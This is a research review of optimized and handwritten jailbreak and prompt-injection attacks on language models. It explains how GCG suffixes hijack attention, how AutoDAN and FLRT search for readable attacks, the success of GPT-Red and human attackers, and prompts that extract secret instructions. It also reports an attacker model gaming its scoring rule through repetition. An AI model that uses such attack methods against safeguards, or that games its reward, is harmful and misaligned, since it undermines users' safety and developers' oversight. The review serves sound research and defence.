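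They also converted each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar late convergence for images. An unreadable prompt can thus produce a familiar output even though the model processes it differently in the middle layers. This different processing may not depend on specialized parts of the model, though. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, the effect in most layers was about as large for ordinary prompts as for optimized ones.

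The most detailed evidence on the route comes from attack research, where the optimized prompt is a suffix added to a request and the target quantity is the probability that the model's reply opens with agreement. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 such suffixes on Google's Gemma-2-2B-it, combined with 741 harmful requests. A few fixed template tokens between the suffix and the reply mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Information from the suffix can reach these tokens only through attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

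Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. The attacks consistently failed when attention to the template tokens was blocked, but blocking it to other groups mattered only occasionally. They then took 300 pairs of prompts, each with one success and one failure on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one made most of the failures succeed. They call the effect shallow because it passes through a few tokens just before the answer and depends little on the suffix once the answer has begun.

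To measure the suffix's influence at the last template token, they split the attention output there into the parts contributed by earlier tokens. If *y* is the whole output and *s* is the part from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

*D = (s · y) / (y · y)*

and the dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes averaged more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes of similar length, which included random words, natural sentences, formatting instructions and attack text written by people. In some layers, almost nothing was left of the request's own contribution.

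Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation at layer 20 was a moderate 0.55 across 350 suffixes, and 0.62 in a smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The relationship held even when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that ended in refusal, so it was not simply a by-product of success. They also shrank the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On a set of prompts that had succeeded 60% of the time, this cut the success rate to 9% in Gemma, 16% in Qwen and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points.

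This may help explain why the suffix doesn't have to be readable. If it works partly by outweighing the request, its words don't need to express an argument or an instruction. But dominance measures only how much the suffix contributes at that point, not what it contributes.

### Meaning in the activations and in the text

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. Each pair had 2,000 stories, half for each side. They subtracted a model's average activations on one side's stories from its average activations on the other's to get a direction for the pair, so they had a label for each direction before applying it to an attack.

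They then used a faster version of GCG to optimize suffixes for 620 harmful requests in each of three models. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity (which runs from −1 to 1) between the average activations and each concept direction, with and without the suffix. The largest shifts were mostly from safe behaviour towards its opposite. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the activations shifted by 0.196 from resisting harmful requests framed as hypothetical towards complying with them, and by 0.193 from rejecting harmful requests written in cipher towards fulfilling them.

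These labels need some caution. The dictionary consists of concepts chosen for their relevance to safety, so a safety-related label was likely to rank first. Llama's ten largest shifts also included "inclusive design" to "exclusive design" and "guilt" to "innocence", which have no obvious connection to the requests. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction. The baseline was the request with no suffix. A comparison with random suffixes of the same length would show how much of the shift any appended gibberish would cause.

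Steering gives stronger evidence. For each model, Scherbakov and colleagues took the five concepts with the largest shifts at a fixed layer and pushed the activations back towards the safe side, one concept at a time. They did the same with random directions as a control. An automatic grader scored the replies to 520 of the requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully harmful.

| Model | No steering | Concept directions | Random directions |
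|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen, steering along the concept directions removed most of the suffixes' effect. Steering along random directions at the same strength lowered the score by far less, but still by more than a quarter, so the attack is somewhat fragile to any disturbance. Steering the opposite way along the concept directions left the score at 0.549. The effect in Llama was smaller but clearer, because random steering made almost no difference. Gemma provides little evidence either way, because the suffixes seldom worked on it. On 100 harmless prompts, the steering caused almost no refusals in any of the models.

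The concept directions therefore capture something that the attack depends on, at least in Qwen and Llama. Their names came from the stories and the shifts came from the activations, so the analysis does not depend on anyone reading the suffixes. Researchers could apply it to a readable prompt in the same way.

The text of an unreadable prompt can still contain clues. Melamed and colleagues optimized a string to imitate an ordinary prompt that asks Pythia-1.4B to "construct a web address for a book recommendation website". The string is gibberish, but it includes "books", "gateway" and "URL", from which a reader could guess the subject fairly well. When tokens were removed one by one, a cluster of punctuation at the end had the largest effect and "URL" had the second largest. "Books" was not among the top three.

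## AutoDAN: attack prompts built to be readable

GCG's suffixes are easy to detect because their perplexity is far above that of ordinary text. Attack researchers therefore wanted automated searches that produce readable prompts, and two groups published one in October 2023. Both called their method AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a family of attack prompts that users wrote by hand. Liu, Xu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) starts the search from such a prompt. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) starts from no text, so only this method can show whether readable strategies appear when nobody supplies them.

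### A search that starts from human writing

Liu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. A language model first rewrote the handwritten prompt in many ways. In each round, the algorithm scored each version by how likely it made an agreeing reply and kept the best. It then created new versions by swapping sentences between prompts, replacing words with higher-scoring near-synonyms, and having the language model rewrite some of the text again.

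AutoDAN prompts optimized on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, succeeded on 71% of requests to another open model, Guanaco-7B, compared with 12% for GCG prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that meaningful prompts inherently transfer better between models. But the handwritten prompt that AutoDAN started from succeeded on Guanaco 36% of the time without optimization, so some of the transfer probably came from the starting text.

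The attack's success rate also depended on the starting text. On Llama-2, a basic version of the algorithm succeeded on 42% of requests when it began with the "Do Anything Now" prompt and on 27% when it began with a different instruction of similar length. Both starting texts were readable and already contained a strategy, so it is unsurprising that the optimized prompts were readable and contained one too.

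### Writing a prompt from left to right

From here on, AutoDAN means the method of Zhu and colleagues. It builds a suffix by adding one token at a time to the end, as a language model does when it writes. Let *t* be all the text so far and *x* a candidate for the next token. The score of *x* is

*S(x) = w f(t + x) + ln p(x | t)*

where *f* is the logarithm of the target reply's probability, *p(x | t)* is the probability of *x* as the next token, and *w* is a weight, set to 100 in the main experiments. The search chooses each token as follows:

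1. Use the same kind of gradient as GCG to estimate how every token in the vocabulary would affect *f*. Combine this estimate with each token's log probability as a continuation, and shortlist the 512 best.
2. Calculate *S* exactly for the shortlisted tokens and draw one at random, strongly favouring high scores.
3. Repeat both steps until the same token comes out on top twice, which takes about four rounds. Then fix the token and move on to the next position.

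The weight on the target reply stays the same throughout, but the target tends to decide the next token only where many continuations are natural. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "by", which many words can follow, and "by inject", which almost has to continue with "ing". If the two most likely continuations have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08, their logarithms differ by 0.22. With a weight of 100, the less likely one then scores higher if it makes the target reply 0.3% more probable. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001, the difference is 6.9, and the less likely token has to make the target reply about 7% more probable.

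An improvement of 7% is not a very demanding requirement, so the text's readability must depend largely on the shortlist. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the continuation probabilities out of the shortlist, which raised the perplexity of the suffixes above 100. Leaving the target out of either step reduced success almost to zero.

Zhu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with ordinary GCG and with a version of GCG that has a perplexity penalty. They tried penalties of different strengths, but GCG never achieved both low perplexity and a high success rate. The penalized version still takes its shortlist from the gradient alone and applies the penalty only when it chooses among the shortlisted tokens. By then there is often no readable token left. GCG also swaps tokens in the middle of a fixed string, where a replacement has to fit the words on both sides. A new token in AutoDAN only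 has to fit what comes before it, but AutoDAN cannot go back and improve an earlier word.

### Results on Vicuna-7B

Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B using either 1 or 25 harmful requests, then tested them on 25 new requests. They also sent suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They usually counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a standard refusal phrase.

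| Measure | GCG | GCG with penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the suffix | 287,884 | 1,143 | 12 |
| Success on new requests, optimized on one | 44.0% | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| Success on new requests, optimized on 25 | 96.4% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| Transfer to GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| Transfer to GPT-4 | 0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |

The perplexities were computed with the larger model Vicuna-13B. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text. GCG's figure is nine times that, so Vicuna-13B assigned the suffixes a lower probability than uniform guessing would. But the figure is an average over five runs, and one extreme run can account for most of such an average.

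AutoDAN's perplexity of 12 is also far below the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, so its text was considerably more predictable than what people write. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 2.5, just below the range that Graham and colleagues accept. The figure may be low partly because it was measured with Vicuna-13B, a close relative of the model that supplied the continuation probabilities. It cannot be compared directly with the perplexity of 46 for Liu and colleagues' prompts, which was measured with the much older GPT-2.

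The low perplexity seems to reflect readable text here, since the examples Zhu and colleagues published read as English. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a paper on a later attack method, reports a prompt that was nonsensical and repetitive despite a perplexity of 17.6.

### Does readability help a prompt generalize?

When Zhu and colleagues optimized on a single request, AutoDAN's suffixes worked on new requests much more often than GCG's. With 25 requests, GCG did better. This may be because a search using only one request can overfit to it, and AutoDAN's preference for likely text limits the overfitting. Adding more requests also limits it, so the fluency constraint is no longer needed for that purpose. If so, readable suffixes can generalize better even if their wording does not explain how they work.

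AutoDAN's advantage after optimizing on one request was also less consistent across models. On Guanaco-7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 69.3% of new requests and penalized GCG on 70.4%. On Pythia-12B, GCG succeeded on 88.7% and AutoDAN on 82.0%, but Pythia complied with 84% of the requests without any suffix, so this test could hardly distinguish the methods.

Llama-2 is more informative because it refuses more firmly. When the target's weight was raised to 150, AutoDAN succeeded on 35.0% of new requests, compared with 11.7% for GCG, but the perplexity of AutoDAN's suffixes rose to 769. At weights of 70 and 100, their perplexity was around 200 and their success rate was only 10% to 11%. AutoDAN beat GCG on Llama-2 only when its suffixes were less readable, which suggests that low perplexity is not enough to make a suffix generalize. This doesn't show that unreadable text generalizes better, because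 the higher weight also makes the search favor the target more strongly.

GCG's text can also work on requests other than the one it was optimized on. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each of their 1,200 GCG suffixes on a single request, and most worked on at least 2% of the requests they tested. That is a low threshold, but Zhu and colleagues' figure of 44.0% for GCG supports the same conclusion.

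### Does readability help a prompt transfer?

The transfer results are the strongest evidence for readable prompts. AutoDAN's suffixes succeeded about four times as often as GCG's on GPT-3.5, and GCG's did not work at all on GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues reached these models through a Microsoft service that first filters harmful prompts, but the filter let through more of GCG's prompts than AutoDAN's, so the difference in success must come from the models themselves.

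Penalized GCG transferred slightly worse than ordinary GCG to GPT-3.5 and slightly better to GPT-4, even though its prompts had a perplexity of 1,143 rather than 287,884. Transfer therefore did not improve steadily as perplexity fell. Readability could still be what matters, since text with a perplexity of 1,143 is mostly unreadable.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer an explanation of transfer based on attack strength and model similarity rather than readability. They tested 10,329 attack inputs on 20 open models. They measured the similarity of each pair of models by how far the two agreed on which of 10,000 harmless prompts were closest to each other in their activations. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair showed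 weak transfer. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, the two became more similar and attacks transferred better between them.

It is risky to treat transfer as a sign that a prompt expresses a concept the models share. Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it may simply resemble GPT-3.5. But that resemblance is the same whichever method writes the prompt, so it cannot by itself explain why AutoDAN's prompts transferred better than GCG's. AutoDAN's prompts could have transferred better if they were stronger attacks, but GCG had the higher success rate on Vicuna after optimizing on 25 requests.

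A more plausible explanation is that GCG often finds suffixes that rely on peculiarities of the one model it searches on. Zou and colleagues had optimized on several models at once to make their suffixes transfer, which discourages such reliance. A preference for likely text may have a similar effect, because different models learn from much of the same ordinary writing and probably process it in similar ways. If so, readability helps transfer mainly by excluding strange strings that work on only one model.

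### Length, older models and the test for success

Zhu and colleagues limited GCG's suffixes to 20 tokens, while AutoDAN could write more than 200. AutoDAN usually reached its highest success rate within 50 tokens, so its prompts in the comparison may often have been about twice as long as GCG's. A longer prompt gives the search more tokens to choose. Thompson and Sklar ran five optimizations at each of several lengths and found that longer prompts scored better on a combined measure of attack strength and fluency. Part of AutoDAN's advantage could therefore come from length, and a fair test would give both methods the same number of tokens.

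Matching refusal phrases also overstates success, because a reply can contain none of the listed phrases and still be harmless or off topic. Zhu and colleagues checked this by hand-labelling 600 replies to AutoDAN's prompts.

| Model | Success by matching phrases | Success by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 23.5% | 10.5% |

The error was proportionally largest for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues noticed that more capable models often start by going along with a prompt and then switch to something harmless. Readable prompts that set up a story or a format may encourage such replies more than gibberish does, in which case the test is biased towards AutoDAN. If the same proportions apply to the transfer results, AutoDAN's rates fall to roughly 51% on GPT-3.5 and 13% on GPT-4. This correction is only rough, but both rates are still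 well above GCG's uncorrected figures.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and Vicuna was easy to attack even then. Thompson and Sklar warn that methods which work on it may not work well against models with stronger safety training. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared several attacks on ten open models, including newer ones. They held every attack to the same minimum level of fluency, based on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. Averaged over the models, GCG succeeded on 24% of requests under this constraint and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN on 19%. On Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN's success rate was close to zero, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 61%. The conditions differed, since Boreiko and colleagues gave every model an instruction to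 behave safely and Liu and colleagues gave Llama-2 none.

So a method built for fluency had no general advantage in that comparison. But the limit was loose enough to allow 99.9% of ordinary text, and a string can meet it without being readable. The comparison also left out Zhu and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show whether their transfer results would hold on newer models.

### The strategies that emerged

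Zhu and colleagues sorted AutoDAN's readable suffixes into two main categories. Some shift the setting, for example to fiction, a foreign language or computer code. Others add detailed instructions about format, style or sources. People who write such prompts by hand use both strategies, but AutoDAN found both without examples of handwritten prompts or descriptions of the strategies.

The categories correspond to an existing account of why safety training fails, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. They argue that safety training covers a narrower range of situations than a model can handle, so refusals may not carry over to unusual settings, and that training to follow instructions can conflict with training to refuse. Zhu and colleagues link shifts of setting to the gap in coverage, and detailed instructions to the conflict.

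This hypothesis is reasonable, but the text of the suffixes is weak evidence for it because the fluency constraint could produce much of the same content. Each suffix directly follows a request to write or make something, and phrases about where, how or in what form to do it are among the most natural continuations. A language model would write many of them even if the text were not being optimized toward a target.

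The target must contribute something, since almost no attacks succeeded without it. It might select particular words among natural continuations, while the language model determines the general type of phrase. To test this, researchers could generate continuations without the target, sort them into the same categories, and check whether shifts of setting and detailed instructions become more common when the target is added. They could also reword a successful suffix while keeping its strategy. If success depends on the strategy, most of the reworded suffixes should work too.

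Some published suffixes contain passages that fit neither strategy. One includes a reminder that illegal content is not allowed, followed by a polite agreement to comply. This makes sense as a likely continuation of the conversation, but it is unclear how it would help the attack.

Zhu and colleagues also used AutoDAN to make Vicuna-7B reveal instructions that it had been told to keep secret. A plain handwritten request for the instructions succeeded 2.0% of the time, while AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 95.6% of the time. One of the AutoDAN prompts they show is also a short, polite request for much the same thing. A reader would understand it and correctly guess its purpose, but could not tell from its meaning why it should work so much better than the handwritten one.

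### FLRT: matching a model that complies

Thompson and Sklar's FLRT (Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming) fine-tunes a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses, then searches for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the copy. This replaces the usual target, a reply that opens by agreeing. The search can match either the copy's output probabilities or its internal activations at a chosen layer. The "teacher" is only this fine-tuned copy, although Graham and colleagues describe FLRT as refining prompts through a teacher model's feedback. The search inserts, swaps and deletes tokens, choosing new ones from those to which a language model assigns high probability. To keep the text readable, the full method averages perplexity over several models and penalizes repeated tokens. The best-known result, 96% success on Llama-2-7B at a perplexity of 33, used neither the averaging nor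 the repetition penalty, and many of its prompts repeat tokens, so it shows little about readable text. It also shows little about internal activations, because the search matched output probabilities.

Thompson and Sklar also optimized one prompt on three models at once, using all the fluency terms. It had a perplexity of about 118 and succeeded on 88% to 90% of new requests to those models. It also worked on 69% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 12% to 15% of those to versions of GPT-4 and 3% of those to Llama-3-8B. Much of the prompt is a long, dreamlike passage unrelated to any request. Thompson and Sklar write that they are unsure what to make of it, but removing most of it reduced success on Llama-2 from 90% to 76%.

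Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, adapted FLRT to test a current small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for an unwanted behaviour. Their version used no gradients and replaced the fine-tuned copy of the model with a prompted one. The behaviour's average score was 33.5% with FLRT and 51.0% when they used the same computing time to run ordinary conversations repeatedly and keep the best. They found that FLRT's inputs were closer to natural language than those of most token searches but still looked different from what users write.

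## Attacks written by people, compared with automated search

People who write attack prompts by hand usually see only the model's responses. They can't use gradients or activations to guide their search, so they rely on the meaning of the text and on trial and error. Their successes show what people can achieve with readable text and no access to the model's internals.

### A competition with 500 participants

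In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers to test 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The targets were agents, language models that use tools such as email and calendars to carry out a user's task. Participants used prompt injection, which means they wrote text for the agent to come across while it worked, trying to make it do something its user had not asked for. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, revise their text and try again.

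At least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The evolutionary search attempted 29 of the same scenarios, using up to 800 queries to the target in each, and succeeded in 69%. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms break image classifiers' defences far more effectively than any person could. But they call gradient methods for text "still unreliable", partly because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

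But the evolutionary search that people collectively beat in the competition also produced readable text, so the competition did not compare readable text with gibberish. The search uses no gradients. Instead, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes each new candidate after reading earlier attempts and their scores, and the published examples are as readable as human writing. Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time. Their reinforcement-learning attack, in which a language model also writes the text, reached 98% against the same defence.

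### Why people and algorithms are hard to compare

Nasr and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious when comparing people with automated search. Participants in an open competition range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same text repeatedly, so the average participant's results are a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. An algorithm may need far more attempts than a person to succeed but still take less time, and the cost of each attempt differs greatly between the two.

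The comparison on 29 scenarios has further problems. Up to 500 people could attempt each scenario, whereas the search ran only once on each. Its results vary a lot between runs, so several runs per scenario would probably have raised its score. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Most submissions failed. The success rate was 0.2% to 0.3% against GPT-5 mini with one of the defences, and 44% against Gemini 2.5 Flash with a different defence. If every submission had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 submissions would include at least one success about 86% of the time, so attackers can collectively score 100% even when almost every submission fails.

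This limits what we can learn from a readable attack that succeeds. Someone who writes an attack by hand presumably has some idea of why it should work, and a reader can usually guess that idea. But if hundreds of other attacks based on a similar idea failed, the idea doesn't explain why this one succeeded. This argument is strong only if the failures were serious attempts, and many probably were not.

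The competition's scoring may also have made the texts less like ordinary prose. A successful participant received 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which rewarded people for writing short texts rather than natural ones.

### GPT-Red

In 2026, an automated attacker did much better than people on a test of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The model started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play. It earned reward when a target model failed, while the target models, trained at the same time, earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the targets improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

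Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, using scenarios that differed from those in its training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

That 13% cannot be compared with the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' competition, because Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average success rate, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from testing drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without this access did about as well as people, and it improved considerably once it could test its attacks.

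Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every setting, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. It was also trained less on multi-turn conversations and on requests for harmful information, the kind that GCG and AutoDAN targeted.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition worked on the new model, and OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in the conversation itself, did. Whether a readable text works can therefore depend on how developers trained one version of a model, and its success may reveal little about concepts that later versions keep.

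### Readable text without a fluency penalty

The published examples of GPT-Red's attacks are readable, although many look like system messages, file contents or code rather than ordinary prose. GPT-Red's reward for prompt injections depended on whether the attack succeeded and followed the rules, and included no term for perplexity. GPT-Red could also write and run programs to build its attacks, so it could easily have produced repetitive or garbled strings.

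It was not completely free, however, because automatic checks sometimes rejected attacks that were too long or did not match the format a tool would return. In the training on harmful requests, they also rejected attacks that did not resemble a plausible user conversation. These checks must have removed some strange text, but many kinds of gibberish would fit inside an email or a document of the right length.

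The fluency more likely comes from the model writing the attacks. GPT-Red started as a language model trained on huge amounts of human text, so it produces likely text by default. A fluency penalty puts a prior into the score, whereas here a similar prior determines which candidates the search proposes. The same applies to Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search. Such methods can produce readable results without a penalty, and this readability is not evidence that the target responds better to meaningful text, because the search hardly tries anything else.

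Training can still move a language model away from ordinary writing if other kinds of text score well. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker was supposed to get a target model to output a particular term. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues treat this as exploiting the scoring rule, since it is not meaningful evidence about the defence.

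An advantage of readable attacks is that a person can turn them into hypotheses. GPT-Red found a class of attack that Wallace and colleagues considered new at the time, in which the planted text resembles the target model's own reasoning. The target then continues as if it had reached the text's conclusions itself. This suggests that models recognize their own reasoning partly by its style, which researchers could test by changing only the style of the text around a fixed instruction. Attacks of this class worked on a wide range of models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their evolutionary search, and AutoDAN found strategies that people already used.

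Individual texts transferred less reliably. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, and many failed. This was a demanding test of transfer because GPT-Red had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses, but it shows that readable text can be as specific to one model as a string from GCG.

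### Do handwritten and optimized attacks change the same activations?

Success rates can't show whether readable and unreadable attacks work in the same way inside a model, and few studies have compared the two directly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) came closest in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which studied 25 kinds of attack on four open chat models. Most were handwritten templates, and two used GCG. For each request, they measured how the attack changed a middle layer's activations at the last token of the instruction. They averaged these changes to get a direction for each kind of attack that worked well enough.

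The GCG suffixes formed their own cluster, even though each was a different string with no meaning a person could recognize. The directions for different kinds of attack mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so this overlap is substantial. But at a similarity of 0.5, the shared part accounts for only a quarter of a direction's squared length.

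Ball and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They subtracted each direction from the activations during attacks that had previously succeeded, and separately added it during plain harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests on which the model complied. GCG worked too rarely on the fourth model to be included.

| Change to the activations | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B |
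|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the GCG direction during attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract a random direction during attacks | 66% | 57% | 61% |
| Add the GCG direction to plain requests | 79% | 89% | 93% |
| Add a random direction to plain requests | 3% | 19% | 0% |

The attacks in the top two rows were mostly handwritten, so a direction derived from gibberish stopped readable attacks. Conversely, on Vicuna-13B, directions derived from two kinds of handwritten attack each stopped all 260 test attacks, including 20 gibberish ones made with GCG.

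This is good evidence that the two kinds of attack share a component that affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that they work by the same mechanism. Every successful attack has to move the model from refusing to complying, so some overlap near that decision is almost guaranteed. Subtracting the shared component could restore refusal even if the attacks had removed it in different ways. A random direction is also a weak control, and directions from harmless additions of similar length would be a better one.

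Ben-Tov and colleagues measured higher dominance for GCG suffixes than for handwritten attack text, which is one sign that the model processes the two differently.

Ball and colleagues considered whether the common component is a drop in how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Most of the effective attacks reduced the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction, but larger drops did not reliably come with higher success rates. On Qwen, one handwritten attack with a fairly small drop succeeded 97% of the time.

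Readable attacks also differ in which internal direction they move. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. "Do Anything Now" prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Prompts rewritten by a language model suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and the refusal signal remained. The study left out gradient-based attacks because earlier work had analysed them, so its results cannot show where GCG would fall.

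Kirch, Weisser and colleagues provide evidence against a single shared mechanism across jailbreaks in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. For methods included in the training data, the classifiers were right over 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% on the others. For a method left out of the training data, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual classifiers often did worse than chance.

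Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features, though they allow that a universal feature might exist that their classifiers could not detect. This is compatible with Ball and colleagues' result, because Ball and colleagues' directions capture what an attack changes on average, while Kirch and colleagues' classifiers distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Attacks could share a large component and still succeed or fail for different reasons. Kirch and colleagues also did not test handwritten and optimized methods as separate groups, so the differences they found may have nothing to do with readability.

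*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes a method that allows a finer comparison. The method takes a successful attack and the plain request that the model refuses, then replaces the attack's activations with those from the plain request, changing one latent at one token each time, until the model refuses again. On a Llama chat model this took six changes on average, whereas two earlier methods generally failed even after 20.

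In later layers, nearly all the effective changes were at punctuation and the template tokens before the reply, where Ben-Tov and colleagues had located the effect of GCG suffixes. This agreement is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because a model computes the first token of its reply at the last template token, so any successful attack must change the computation there. If a handwritten attack and a GCG suffix for the same request needed changes to the same few latents, especially in earlier layers, that would be much stronger evidence than either this agreement or similar average directions.

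## Unreadable prompts that work like ordinary ones

An attack suffix only has to make a model comply instead of refuse, and many different changes could do that. An unreadable prompt is better evidence that gibberish can carry meaning if it makes a model answer one particular question much as it would in plain English. The prompt must then contain information about the question, and a person may be able to work out which parts contain it.

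### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had the open model Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to an ordinary prompt, then used GCG to search for another prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. They call the result an evil twin because it works like the original but people can't read it.

They measured how closely a twin matches the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

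*KL = E[ln P(d | o) − ln P(d | t)]*

Here *o* is the original prompt, *t* is the twin, and *P(d | o)* is the probability that the model writes reply *d* after the original. E is the average over replies the model writes after the original. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every reply the same probability. The first term doesn't depend on *t*, so a search that maximizes the likelihood of the sampled replies also minimizes the estimated divergence.

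One original prompt was "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." Given the 100 replies, GPT-4 generated "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", which has a divergence of 14.0. The optimized prompt contains the string "Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI" and has a divergence of 4.3.

A divergence of 4.3 means that a typical reply is about 74 times as likely after the original as after the twin. For GPT-4's paraphrase, the ratio is about 1.2 million. These ratios are for whole replies. In a 100-token reply, each token would on average be about 4% more likely after the original than after the twin, and about 15% more likely than after the paraphrase. So the paraphrase is still a reasonable prompt, but it asks for a list of issues instead of an opinion, and KL divergence counts differences in tone and format as well as subject.

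The optimized prompt can also keep a detail that the paraphrase loses. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 suggested a general question about aerating soil in a garden, which has a divergence of 19.4. The optimized prompt contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two", and has a divergence of 3.7.

GCG produced the most successful twins when it started from GPT-4's suggestions. On 100 prompts, it beat those suggestions 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens and 92% of the time when it started from a suggestion. Many of the readable words in the more successful twins are left over from the suggestions.

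### What a fluency penalty cost

Melamed and colleagues also added a fluency penalty to the search. The version without the penalty came closer to the original on 70% of prompts. A perfect search could never find a closer match with the penalty than without it, so some loss is unsurprising. But these searches were far from perfect, and the two versions often started from different GPT-4 suggestions, which adds noise to the comparison.

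The penalized prompts were still mostly unreadable. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the penalized search returned a few fragments followed by "when atomic weapons född used". This prompt's divergence was 0.7, compared with 4.4 for the one from the unpenalized search. The 70% figure compares very garbled text with slightly less garbled text, so it doesn't show that readable prompts match worse. The penalized search did better than GPT-4's fully readable, unoptimized suggestion on 81% of prompts.

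Another restriction limited the search to tokens that occur in a sample of English text. This removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but the resulting prompts matched the originals about as well as before, so the foreign words and odd characters are apparently not essential.

### Do evil twins transfer?

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B's own replies received the top rating for 71 prompts, compared with 75 for Gemini Pro, 63 for GPT-3.5, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku.

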